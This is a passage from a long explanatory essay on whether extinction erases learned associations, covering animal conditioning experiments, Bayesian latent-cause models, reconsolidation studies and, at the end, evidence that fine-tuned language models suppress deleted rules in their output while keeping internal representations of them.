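A cue that has always signalled the absence of food, like the buzzer in the Rescorla-Wagner example, keeps its inhibitory power in new places, so inhibition is not always tied to the place where an animal learns it. *Contextual control of first- and second-learned excitation and inhibition* (2009) cites two studies in which this inhibition transferred without loss, along with later work by James Nelson supporting the explanation that context matters most for whatever an animal learns second about a cue.

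Counterconditioning, in which a cue comes to signal a different outcome, makes a good test because the order of the two outcomes can be reversed. In 1990 Peck and Bouton paired a tone with shock in one context and then with food in another. When the rats returned to the first context, their fear came back and their food-seeking disappeared. Other rats learned about food first and shock second, and their food-seeking came back when they returned to the first context. In both cases, what the animals learned second was tied to its context.

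The effect also seems specific to the cue. *Appetitive conditioning is not context specific when learned during extinction* reports that an association rats formed during extinction carried over to other contexts, so extinction does not seem to make everything rats learn in a room specific to that room. It is as if the animal stores its first lesson about a cue as a general rule and the second as an exception for certain circumstances.

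After extinction, the original learning can also depend on context. ABC renewal is weaker than ABA renewal, which suggests that the original learning is then stronger in the place where it began. Harris and colleagues found that fear that was independent of context before extinction became more dependent on it afterwards. Bouton suggests that once a cue is ambiguous, both of its meanings may depend partly on context.

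### How much of the association survives

Recovery proves only that some of the original learning survived. In Bouton and King's experiment, the fear that returned was weaker than the fear of rats that had never undergone extinction. Bouton and colleagues suggest that the rats may have generalised between the chambers, or that one part of extinction learning applies everywhere. Either would weaken the response while leaving the original association intact. Partial loss of the association would also weaken the response.

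The amount of extinguished behaviour that returns varies widely between experiments. In Bouton's laboratory, the first response after a delay following extinction has sometimes been as strong as at the end of conditioning. Mystkowski and colleagues (2002) exposed students who feared spiders to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress that the session had removed returned in students tested in the other setting, compared with about 7.5% in those tested in the same one. Collins and Brandon (2002) exposed social drinkers to the sight and smell of beer until they salivated less and felt less urge to drink. When the drinkers were tested in a different room, between 69% and 92% of the lost response returned.

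These percentages measure behaviour, which need not be proportional to the strength of the stored association. If half an association is enough to make a rat freeze for the whole tone, full recovery of freezing would not show that the whole association had survived. Rescorla has gone further than most in suggesting that later learning may leave the original meaning perfectly preserved, but the recovery effects cannot establish this.

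Some evidence suggests that the conditions of extinction affect how much of an association is lost. In their third experiment, Rescorla and Cunningham played rats tones without shock on alternate days. On the days between, one group received shocks that followed a light, so these rats were still fearful when they next heard the tone. A second group received the same shocks but heard the tone only after several presentations of the light without shock had reduced their fear. The researchers then paired the tone with shock once and tested all the rats in the same way. The suppression ratio was 0.37 in the group that had undergone extinction while fearful, 0.18 in the group whose fear had first been reduced, and 0.03, close to complete suppression, in a group that had received no extra shocks.

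The number of shocks may explain part of the last difference, since repeated shocks can become less effective. It cannot easily explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.18, because both groups had the same history of shocks. Rescorla and Cunningham concluded that omitting a shock weakens the association more when the rat has a strong representation of the shock. They again measured the speed of relearning, which inhibition can also reduce.

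Bouton, Maren and McNally (2021) conclude in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* that extinction does not depend "substantially" on erasure. This fits the evidence better than the claim that extinction never erases any of the original learning.

### Learners that infer a hidden situation

Bouton's account does not explain how an animal decides that it has entered a context with different rules. In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, Redish and colleagues (2007) pointed out that the standard temporal-difference rule, which unlearns the old value, cannot produce renewal. Their model adds a process that sorts observations into situations, and it learns separate values for each situation.

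Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, model the sorting of trials as statistical inference. The learner assumes that a hidden (latent) cause produces each trial's events, with no fixed limit on the number of causes. It uses Bayes' rule to judge whether a trial comes from a familiar cause or a new one. If tones without food seem to come from a new cause, the learner attributes them to that cause, and the old association stays unchanged.

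A version with only two situations shows the arithmetic. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone brings food on 95% of trials. At the start of a session it gives a 5% chance to a new situation about which it knows nothing, so that every food rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. In the old situation, the chance of k omissions in a row is 0.05ᵏ. In the new one it is 1/(k + 1), the average over all possible food rates. Bayes' rule then gives

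odds of a new situation = (0.05 / 0.95) × [1/(k + 1)] / 0.05ᵏ

After one omission the probability is 34% (odds of 0.53). It rises to 88% after two omissions and 99% after three.

The rat can now divide what it learns between the two situations. Suppose it corrects its old estimate at a learning rate of 0.2, multiplied by the probability that the old situation still holds. The first omission lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0.83, the second lowers it to 0.80, and later ones hardly change it. If the rat had only one situation to learn about, its estimate would fall almost to zero, as it does under the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

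Extinction in an unfamiliar room further protects the old association. If the rat thinks such a room is ten times as likely in a new situation as in the old one, the first omitted reinforcer raises the probability it assigns to a new situation to 84%, and its estimate for the old situation settles at about 0.92.

The same inference explains the recovery effects. Returning to the original room makes it more likely that the old situation applies, so the learner acts on its old estimate again. An unexpected shock has the same effect, because shocks were common in the old situation and absent from the new one. After a long delay, the learner has less reason to think that the most recent situation still holds.

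This account also explains rapid reacquisition. After 20 omissions, the rat's estimate of the food rate in the new situation is 1/22, or about 5%. If the rat later thinks there is only a 5% chance that it is in the old situation, and food then follows the tone once, that chance rises to 48%. The rat learns little about the tone from that one trial, but much about which situation it is in.

An explicit calculation of this kind may not be necessary. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a simulated animal controlled by a deep neural network. It learned a task in one context, underwent extinction in another, and showed renewal when it returned to the first. Nobody had programmed the renewal or told the network that the context had changed. Context-dependent renewal did not occur without experience replay, a procedure that retrains the network on stored records of earlier events.

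### Sudden and gradual changes

On Bouton's account, every form of extinction adds a second meaning to the cue, whereas in latent-cause models, what happens to the old association depends on how surprising the change is. *The computational nature of memory modification* gives the general principle that new events update an existing memory when the learner attributes them to the cause behind that memory, and start a new memory when no known cause predicts them well enough.

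A gradual change should therefore avoid the protection that an abrupt one triggers. Suppose the rat with the 95% estimate has ten trials a session, and the experimenter omits food once in the first session, twice in the second, and so on until no food comes in the tenth. After each session, the rat sets its estimate to the food rate it has just seen. It starts each session with a 5% probability that the situation is new. In the second session, for example, it expects food on 90% of trials and gets it on 80%. These outcomes are about twice as likely under the old situation as under a new one in which every food rate is equally likely, so the probability of a new situation falls to 2.4%. This is the highest it reaches after any session.

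After a gradual change, the rat ends up expecting no food, as it would after an abrupt one, but it has attributed every omission to the old situation. The omissions have replaced its estimate of 95% instead of forming a second memory, so returning the rat to the original room would restore little of the behaviour. Gradual-extinction experiments have since tested this prediction.

The same reasoning may explain the behaviour of Rescorla and Cunningham's fearful rats. Shocks between the extinction sessions may have kept the old situation plausible to the rats, so that they attributed the tones that came without shocks to it and revised the old association. Rescorla and Cunningham's own explanation also accounts for the result.

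All these figures depend on the learner's prior assumptions. If the rat began each session assuming a 50% chance that the situation was new, the second session of the gradual schedule would lower that chance to 32%, and the rat would store a good part of the change separately. Nobody can observe an animal's prior beliefs directly, and a theorist who chooses them after seeing the results can fit many outcomes. The models are more convincing when one set of assumptions explains several effects, as Gershman and colleagues tried to show for renewal and latent inhibition (slow learning about a cue that has often appeared without consequence).

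### Why partial reinforcement slows extinction

Animals rewarded on only some trials keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals rewarded on every trial. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and it occurs even when both groups respond at the same rate beforehand. The effect suggests that persistence depends on more than the strength of an association, because less frequent reward should produce a weaker association and an earlier end to responding.

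In the Bayesian example, one explanation is that a partially rewarded rat persists because each omission gives it less evidence that anything has changed. For a rat used to food on half of its trials, the chance of k omissions in a row in the old situation is 0.5ᵏ. Two omissions therefore raise the probability of a new situation only from 5% to 7%, and it takes ten to reach 83%. For the rat used to food on 95% of trials, two omissions were enough to raise it to 88%.

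John Capaldi's explanation relies on the animal's memory of preceding trials. During partial reinforcement, a rewarded trial often follows an unrewarded one, so the animal learns that recent unrewarded trials are part of the context in which food arrives. A run of unrewarded trials in extinction then closely resembles training. For an animal that has always received food, the first unrewarded trial already changes the context.

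According to a rival theory by Gallistel and Gibbon, an animal learns how much total time with the cue to expect before each reward. Partial reinforcement lengthens that time, so the animal takes longer to notice that the reward has stopped. Capaldi's explanation did better than this one in experiments that Bouton and colleagues describe. Another long-standing explanation is that partially rewarded animals learn to tolerate frustration.

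By Capaldi's reasoning, if rewarded trials remind an animal of conditioning, occasional rewards during extinction should weaken that reminder. Bouton and his colleagues tested rats with a form of extinction in which food still followed one cue in eight. This reduced responding less than complete extinction did, but responding returned more slowly when regular pairings of cue and food resumed. It also ended the tendency of a rewarded trial to trigger a strong response on the next trial.

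### Relapse as a foraging strategy

The theories above describe how an extinguished response returns. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that evolution would favour learners that relapse because reward in the wild rarely stops for good. A flower refills with nectar, prey comes back once a predator has left, and a patch of ground with no seeds today may have some next month. An animal that erased the association at the first failure would have to discover the same source again.

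They match each laboratory effect with a behaviour in the field. Spontaneous recovery resembles the way bumblebees and hummingbirds return to flowers after an interval suited to how quickly the nectar refills. Reinstatement resembles the way an animal that has given up on an area starts searching again when it comes across one piece of food, because food tends to occur in clusters.

When reward first stops, animals often respond faster or harder for a while, which psychologists call an extinction burst. The burst is most common when every response was previously rewarded, and animals used to partial reinforcement do not show it. A European badger digs slowly with one foreleg, then switches to digging faster with both if it does not find food quickly. Animals also try other responses. In resurgence, a rat that has replaced one rewarded action with another returns to the first when the second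 is no longer rewarded. Anselme and Güntürkün summarise these tendencies as trying harder, trying later and trying differently.

Persistence after repeated failure also makes sense for predators whose hunts usually fail. Peregrine falcons succeed in 47% of their hunts, spotted hyenas in 30% and leopards in 14–38%. A leopard that gave up hunting after three failures would starve. The same persistence is useless in a conditioning chamber with one lever and no more food. Psychologists observe that animals steadily disengage there, which the authors regard as partly an artefact of having nothing else to do.

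This explains why keeping an old association could be worthwhile, but not how the brain keeps it. The parallels between foraging and laboratory extinction are also loose. In the laboratory, the experimenter changes the context and stops the reward completely. A foraging animal usually moves itself, and it leaves when the return falls below what it could expect elsewhere, often while food remains. Anselme and Güntürkün acknowledge both differences and accept that ABA renewal has only approximate counterparts in nature, where changes of context, such as the arrival of a predator, matter to the animal in their own right.

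An evolutionary story can also be made to fit almost any behaviour, since both persistence and giving up are useful in some environments. The framework's best protection against this is its prediction that animals that feed on renewable sources such as nectar should show strong spontaneous recovery or renewal, while desert rodents that search for wind-blown seeds should show less. Anselme and Güntürkün say that the framework would be wrong if ecology made no difference, or if giving animals other things to do did not reduce relapses and bursts.

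## Whether any procedure erases a memory in the brain

Ordinary extinction leaves much of an association in place, but researchers have looked for procedures that would remove it. Convincing evidence of erasure requires that the response disappear, not return on any recovery test, and take at least as long to relearn as it took to learn. No procedure has clearly met all these requirements in several laboratories.

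### Extinction minutes after learning

When connected neurons are repeatedly active together, the synapses between them can lastingly strengthen, an effect called long-term potentiation (LTP). Other patterns of activity can reverse LTP, but only if they occur soon afterwards. Myers, Ressler and Davis therefore tested whether early extinction could undo a new fear, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time* (2006). Rats that began extinction 24 to 72 hours after learning to fear a cue showed moderate to strong spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement, while those that began 10 minutes to an hour after showed little or none.

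Stephen Maren's laboratory ran a similar experiment and found the opposite. Rats heard 45 tones without shock, either 15 minutes or 24 hours after conditioning, and both groups froze less as the session went on. The next day, the 24-hour group was less afraid than rats given no extinction, but the 15-minute group was just as afraid as those rats, even when it heard more than 200 tones. *Unrelenting Fear Under Stress* (Maren, 2022) reports that other groups have since found this "immediate extinction deficit" in several species.

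Maren proposes that recent shocks leave an animal too stressed to learn that the danger has passed. Consistent with this, fewer or weaker shocks removed the deficit, and a shock just before extinction at the normal 24-hour delay created one. Propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of the stress chemical noradrenaline, made early extinction last. Rats given the drug without extinction stayed afraid, so it did not work by weakening the fear itself.

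Maren argues that Myers and colleagues' rats showed no relapse because their fear had never properly extinguished. If so, the experiment fails the first requirement for erasure. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept the original result in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* and write that several laboratories have replicated it. Maren also describes an experiment in which early extinction reduced fear in rats that were fairly calm when it began. This shows that early extinction can work in some conditions, but a lasting reduction in fear is much weaker evidence of erasure than the absence of every kind of recovery.

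### Weaker synapses or added inhibition

If extinction simply reversed learning, the synapses that had grown stronger should weaken again, and there is some evidence that they do. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, a review from 2020, describes synaptic changes after extinction that resemble the reversal of long-term potentiation (LTP), and suggests that extinction partly updates the original memory as well as adding a new one. Synapses can weaken by losing AMPA receptors, the proteins through which they respond to the chemical signal glutamate. Merlo, Belluscio and colleagues (2024), in *Memory persistence*, link the removal of these receptors to forgetting.

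There is also good evidence for added inhibition. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which switching off the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, impaired extinction but not the learning of fear. This region connects to clusters of cells in the amygdala that become active during extinction and inhibit the area that drives fear responses. An animal could therefore lose its fear even if the synapses that stored it were as strong as before. The two mechanisms are compatible, and one bout of extinction may involve both.

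Even directly weakening the synapses involved in a memory does not necessarily erase it. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to associate a foot shock with light that activated the nerve fibres carrying sound information to the amygdala. They then stimulated the same fibres in a pattern that weakens synapses, and the fear response disappeared. A pattern that produces LTP brought it back without another shock, so the weakening had left enough in place for it to return.

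### Extinction after a reminder

A new memory takes hours to become stable, and the brain must make new proteins in the process. In 1968, James Misanin, Ralph Miller and Donald Lewis found that an established memory could become fragile again. They briefly presented rats with a cue the animals had learned to fear the day before, then immediately gave an electroconvulsive shock to the brain. The rats later showed no fear of the cue. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues produced a similar loss of fear with a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The usual explanation, called reconsolidation, is that retrieving a memory can make it unstable, and the brain must then stabilise it again.

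Merlo and colleagues add that retrieval alone is not enough, and that the event must also differ moderately from what the animal expected. They say a larger or longer mismatch leads to ordinary extinction instead. It is also unclear whether interrupting reconsolidation destroys the memory. According to *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, animals with this kind of amnesia have recovered the memory when given the same drug again before the test. In those cases at least, the animals seem to have kept the memory but been unable to retrieve it without the drug.

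In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues tried to use the unstable period without drugs. They played rats a single tone without shock as a reminder and began extinction 10 minutes or an hour later. Fear did not return in these rats after a month, in a new place or after unsignalled shocks, but it did return in rats that had extinction outside the unstable period. The researchers concluded that what the rats learned in extinction had been incorporated into the original memory.

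Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported the same effect in people in 2010. Participants learned that one coloured square sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist and another never did. The researchers used sweating, measured as the skin's electrical conductance, as the sign of fear. A day later, some participants saw the first square once as a reminder and began extinction 10 minutes later. Their fear had not returned the next day, and those tested a year later also resisted reinstatement. Fear did return in people who had no reminder or had it six hours before extinction.

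Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the main comparison with 62 people in each group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting the average effect in earlier human studies. At the end of extinction, the difference between responses to the shock square and the safe one was only 0.01 in each group. A day later, it was 0.22 in the group that had the reminder and 0.17 in the group that did not. Shocks also reinstated fear equally in both groups.

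Chalkia and colleagues also found that the 2010 paper had misreported how its researchers excluded participants. In a 2018 correction, those researchers acknowledged that they had judged the recordings by eye while collecting and analysing the data. Their decisions did not match even the criteria in the correction. They had kept three people who failed those criteria and excluded nine who met them.

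Other replications have mostly failed too. In *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size*, each participant learned to fear two cues and was reminded of only one, but fear of both returned equally. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that only a minority of replications succeeded. However, a 2016 meta-analysis by Alexandra Kredlow and colleagues found a small to moderate benefit for human fear, no significant benefit for animal fear, and a large benefit for animals' memories of reward. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that negative results have gone unpublished.

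Defenders of the procedure can argue that it should work only if the reminder makes the memory unstable, which *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* presents as a requirement in rats. Some failures could then be due to reminders that left the memory stable. But nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a reminder made the memory unstable, and this explanation is of little use if researchers apply it only after a negative result.

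The timing of the successes is also hard to explain by a single mechanism. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, rats that had extinction after a reminder showed no reduction in fear 3.25 hours later, while rats that had ordinary extinction did. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, people had lost their fear 30 minutes after the procedure, which is less time than reconsolidation should take.

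The reminder might work for a reason unrelated to reconsolidation. It is itself an extinction trial, so the procedure differs from ordinary extinction only in the 10-minute gap after the first trial. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this unusual gap leads animals to treat the session as a new context. They cite experiments in which relapse was also lower when the extra trial came after extinction, too late to have made the memory modifiable during extinction.

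### Gradually weaker shocks

Latent-cause models predict that a gradual change will revise the old memory, but an abrupt one will leave it unchanged. Samuel Gershman and colleagues tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) by making shocks less frequent rather than stopping them at once. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues made the shocks weaker instead in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024). Their rats first learned that a tone came with a shock of 0.8 milliamperes. One group then received 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamperes on successive days, while another heard the tone alone. Both groups then had further sessions without shock. Two weeks later, the gradual group froze less than the other group.

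The next experiments suggested that the gradual decline in shock strength itself mattered. Rats that received the same weaker shocks in a scrambled order showed as much reinstatement as rats that had ordinary extinction, so exposure to weak shocks was not enough. Dropping the shock straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamperes gave no protection from spontaneous recovery, which is evidence against the explanation that rats came to remember the shock as mild.

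However, gradual extinction led to more recovery than ordinary extinction when it took place in a different chamber from conditioning, or began three weeks after conditioning instead of the next day. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a weaker shock in an unfamiliar setting surprised the rats enough to make them form a new memory. That explanation fits the general idea of latent causes, but the model they had used to design the experiments predicted that neither change would matter. The finding also limits the method's use for people, who usually seek treatment in a different place and long after the original event.

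These experiments are better evidence for a lasting reduction in fear than for erasure. Each group had only eight rats, and the benefit appeared sometimes in the test for spontaneous recovery and sometimes in the test for reinstatement. The researchers attribute this variation to low levels of recovery in some experiments. None of the six experiments measured how quickly rats relearned the fear, so the memory may have been weaker or just harder to trigger.

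### Rewards without the cue

Jeong and colleagues make the strongest recent claim of erasure, for a procedure they call retrospective extinction. The procedure follows from their theory that the brain stores the proportion of rewards that followed the cue and updates it only when a reward arrives.

In the main experiment, mice heard tones A and B equally often, and each brought sucrose half the time. Half of all sucrose deliveries therefore followed tone A, and sucrose arrived on half of all trials. Bayes' rule turns the stored figure into a prediction:

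P(sucrose given A) = P(A given sucrose) × P(sucrose) / P(A) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5

If the mouse now hears only tone A and gets no sucrose, P(sucrose) falls to 0 and so does the prediction. The mouse stops licking, but the stored figure is still 0.5. When the original rule resumes, the mouse needs only to notice that sucrose is common again, and the prediction returns to 0.5.

Suppose instead that nothing follows tone A while sucrose still follows tone B, and that each delivery of sucrose reduces the stored figure for A by 10%. After 20 deliveries, that figure has fallen from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06. When the original rule resumes, P(sucrose) recovers quickly, but the prediction for A recovers only to 0.06, so the mouse has to learn the link again.

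Jeong and colleagues tested the theory with four groups of mice and a version of the second group in which they suppressed dopamine. All the mice went through a phase in which neither tone brought sucrose before the original rule returned.

| Group | How tone A underwent extinction | Relearning of tone A | Relearning of tone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Tone A alone, no sucrose | Fast | Fast |
| G2 | Tone A without sucrose, mixed with tone B, which still brought it half the time | As slow as first learning | Fast |
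| G2 with dopamine suppressed | As in G2, with dopamine neurons inhibited after each sucrose delivery | Fast | Fast |
| G3 | Tone A alone for five days, then only tone B, with sucrose half the time | Slow | Fast |
| G4 | Tone A alone, then sucrose with no tone | Slow | Slow |

Every mouse in G1 relearned to lick for tone A. In G2, 7 of the 19 mice never did, but the groups still differed when those mice were excluded. The release of dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward, followed the same pattern, with the response to tone A returning quickly in G1 and slowly in G2. The tone B control shows that the G2 mice had not become slow learners in general.

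The theory also holds that a burst of dopamine at the time of reward lets the stored figure change. To test this, the researchers used light to inhibit dopamine neurons for five seconds after the sucrose that followed tone B. The mice drank normally but later relearned tone A quickly, as if the deliveries had never weakened its association with sucrose. Control mice, which received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein, relearned slowly.

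The procedure worked with other outcomes too. In one version, mice learned that a tone signalled alcohol. During extinction, the tone played without alcohol, but some mice also received alcohol at unpredictable times between tones. These mice were much slower to relearn the signal. A version with shocks, which used immobility to measure fear, gave the same result. In rats that had learned one cue for sucrose and another for food pellets, the procedure impaired relearning of a cue only when the rats had received that cue's own reward without it.

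### Separating the rule from latent-cause models

Latent causes could still explain the difference between G1 and G2. In G2, the continued rewards after tone B resembled the original training, so a mouse might have decided that the old situation still held and revised what it knew about tone A. In G1, the abrupt end of all sucrose would have signalled a new situation and protected the old memory. Jeong and colleagues found that the model by Redish and colleagues reproduced both results in this way, although the Bayesian versions they simulated did not. The Redish model failed to predict the dopamine result, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the model's details might be responsible rather than its central idea.

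G3 tested the latent-cause theory against the retrospective theory. Its first five days were identical to G1's, so a latent-cause learner should have attributed the missing sucrose to a new situation and kept the old association. Later sessions included rewards but only tone B, so they gave the mice no new evidence about what follows tone A. On the retrospective theory, those rewards still count against tone A because each one arrives without it. The mice relearned tone A slowly, even though the rewards had come more than two days after they stopped licking to it. This result is hard to explain with any theory in which extinction training alone determines whether a memory survives. A latent-cause theory could perhaps explain it if later rewards can also change how the animal sorts earlier events, but someone would have to build and test that version.

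### Contrary evidence

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards that did not follow the cue they had learned. When no cue preceded the extra rewards, the mice licked less to the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither response changed. On the simplest retrospective account, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the original link, because neither follows the original cue.

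Jeong and colleagues reply that mice treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent. A reward after the second cue would then still teach the mice that cues in general come before reward, which would protect the first cue's association for a while. They point to how quickly Qian and colleagues' mice learned the second cue, and to their own G2 mice, which took longer than G1 to stop licking to tone A. The explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the theory after the result. Allowing cues to generalise also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers can independently measure how much they generalise.

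Licking may also be an imperfect measure of what the mice had stored. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments of this kind, the amount of licking follows the dopamine response to the cue rather than the cue's learned value. Either unchanged or reduced licking would then be weak evidence about the underlying association.

Pigeons learn to peck at a lit key that signals food. Lindblom and Jenkins reported in 1981 that this pecking stopped when food no longer depended on the light, but recovered when the food stopped altogether. The recovery is hard to reconcile with erasure, because the birds received no new pairings of light and food. It also conflicts with the Bayes' rule calculation, which predicts no responding when the rate of food is zero. One possible explanation is that food delivered regardless of the light made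 the light no better a signal than the surroundings, and that removing the food restored the contrast. Jeong and colleagues reply that in their own experiments the effect of retrospective extinction persisted through a later period of ordinary extinction. Their result shows that responding does not always recover, but does not explain why it did in the pigeons.

Carolin Warnecke and colleagues found that when fruit flies taste a sugar reward again, all the memories they had associated with it can weaken, according to the University of Basel's *How a sweet treat can change memories*. This resembles what happened in G4, but a researcher quoted by AlphaGalileo interprets it differently, describing the fly memories as "suppressed rather than erased".

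### Whether relearning at the original speed proves erasure

A mouse that had lost only the link between tone A and sucrose would still be used to the apparatus and the task, so it should learn a little faster than an untrained mouse. If it takes just as long, something may be slowing it down. Jeong and colleagues suggest that an animal that has unlearned an association may hesitate to act on it again, which would explain the mice that never relearned. But hesitation is itself learned, and it could hide a surviving association.

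Inhibition is the most likely candidate. In G2, tone A went unrewarded while sucrose continued to arrive, so the tone may have become an inhibitor, like the buzzer in the Rescorla-Wagner example. The same could have happened to the cues in the alcohol and shock experiments. Animals are slow to learn that an inhibitor now brings reward, which could offset any savings. The dopamine experiment does not rule this out. If suppressing dopamine made the sucrose after tone B less effective as a reward, tone A would also have had less chance to become a signal that sucrose was absent.

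G3 is harder to explain by inhibition, because tone A never sounded in a session with sucrose until relearning began. The mice may have entered the final extinction phase expecting sucrose and then learned that tone A meant no sucrose. But tone B also went unrewarded in that phase, and the mice relearned it quickly.

Relearning can also be slow when the association is intact. Jeong and colleagues themselves showed this in mice that had undergone ordinary extinction, which, according to their theory, preserves the memory. They inhibited part of the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, for five seconds after each reward, and the mice hardly relearned until the inhibition ended. The researchers think this region helps an animal update its estimate of how common reward is.

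However, a general effect on learning cannot explain the results for G2 or G3. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, and G1 received no sucrose during either extinction phase. If that gap had made G1 relearn faster, the G2 mice should have been slow to relearn tone B as well, but they were slow only with tone A.

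Playing tone A together with another cue for sucrose would help to separate the remaining explanations. If tone A had become an inhibitor, mice should lick less when the other cue is played with tone A than when it is played with an unfamiliar tone. If the association had only been erased, tone A should reduce licking no more than the unfamiliar tone does. Teaching the mice that tone A and a new tone each predict sucrose would show whether they relearn tone A at the same speed as they learn the new one.

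## What neural networks keep after the training data change

Neural networks once seemed to show the clear erasure that researchers have not found in animals. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network one set of addition facts and then another, and learning the second set wiped out the first. Psychologists call this catastrophic interference, and engineers usually call it catastrophic forgetting. The same kind of network can learn both sets if training alternates between them, so lack of room is not the cause. Other early work suggested that some of the old learning survived. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection a second weight that changed quickly and soon decayed. Their network learned one set of associations and then a second set that seemed to overwrite it. When it rehearsed a few associations from the first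 set, the others came back too. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that even training on new, unrelated associations usually improves imperfect recall of old ones. *Free-Lunch Learning*, a later mathematical treatment, proves that relearning part of a half-forgotten set tends to restore the rest when a network spreads each association over many weights.

Most later work tried to prevent the forgetting. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) sorts the remedies into four groups: limiting how far the weights can move, reserving parts of the network for different tasks, replaying old examples, and resetting some units to keep the network adaptable. The paper still describes the way networks behave as hard to reconcile with extinction in animals, which suppresses a behaviour without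 unlearning it. Two sets of experiments from late 2026 suggest that this contrast between networks and animals is too strong.

### Rules that a network stops using

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language so that they would know all its rules. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. The network receives only these 16. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable pairs that could replace it, much as a language may have six ways to say the same thing.

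The researchers trained transformers with 12.6 million weights for a million steps to predict the next symbol. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and trained the networks for up to ten million more steps on sequences built from the other three. They added no new rules and no penalty for using the deleted ones.

At the start of fine-tuning, deleted rules made up half of those in the networks' output. That share soon fell almost to zero, first for the rules that produce neighbouring symbols and last for the rule at the top of the hierarchy. Each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, which is the square root of the number of pairs kept (three). Luo and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which is weaker for choices higher up because those choices carry less information about the next symbol. Their derivation strictly covers only the lowest level,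 but the measured times fit at all four.

To test whether the network had also lost the rules internally, the researchers replaced a kept pair in an input with a deleted pair of the same meaning, then compared the network's internal representations (the numbers its layers compute) of the two versions. A similarity of 1 means that the network treats the two pairs as equivalent. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps than the output took to change. The networks had stopped producing the deleted rules, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still use it to predict what came next.

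The researchers also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, only on sequences with kept rules, so that it could not learn the deleted ones itself. It still identified the symbols behind deleted rules almost perfectly. A test of behaviour would not have detected this, because when the networks received the first half of a sequence with deleted rules, they completed it almost entirely with kept rules. The old context did not bring back the old output, although it often does in animals.

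After much longer training, the representations deteriorated. The similarity fell towards the level for pairs with different meanings, the probe began to fail, and the networks could no longer interpret text that contained deleted rules.

### Why the output changes first

These networks learned with Adam, an optimisation method that rescales each update so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the size of its gradient. If all the pushes on a weight point the same way, it moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If they point up and down at random, most of them cancel, and the typical distance is only η√t. Moving a weight by a distance d therefore takes d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. For a distance of 0.01:

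| Learning rate | Steps if the pushes agree | Steps if the pushes are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 33 | 1,100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00003 | 333 | 111,000 |

Any probability that a network gives to a deleted rule is an error on the new data, so training consistently discourages the network from producing that rule. The new data contain no deleted rules to interpret, so training on them does not steadily strengthen or weaken the network's ability to interpret such rules. Luo and colleagues proposed that this ability wears away through random variation between batches of training examples. They tested this by training at the three learning rates in the table. The output curves coincided when they multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, and the representation curves coincided when they multiplied it by the square of the learning rate.

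Another possibility was that ever stronger suppression eventually damaged the representations. To check, they changed the loss to ignore any wrong symbol whose score had already fallen far below the highest one. Suppression then stopped increasing at a low level, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before.

A lower learning rate therefore protects old knowledge more than it delays new behaviour. Cutting the rate to a tenth makes suppression take ten times as many steps and the random drift a hundred times as many.

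Trainers can also influence the drift directly with weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight. An unused weight shrinks by nearly two-thirds in 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. That is 100,000 steps when η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When this time was shorter than the drift needed to erase the representations of the deleted rules, the networks lost them after about 1/(ηλ) steps. When it was longer, the drift erased them first and weight decay made little difference.

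Pulling each weight back towards its value before fine-tuning had the opposite effect. A weak pull delayed the loss, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. Neither treatment changed how quickly the networks stopped producing the deleted rules. Stopping requires moving the weights only slightly. A network can therefore suppress a behaviour throughout long training while keeping what the behaviour depended on.

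### Relearning before and after the drift

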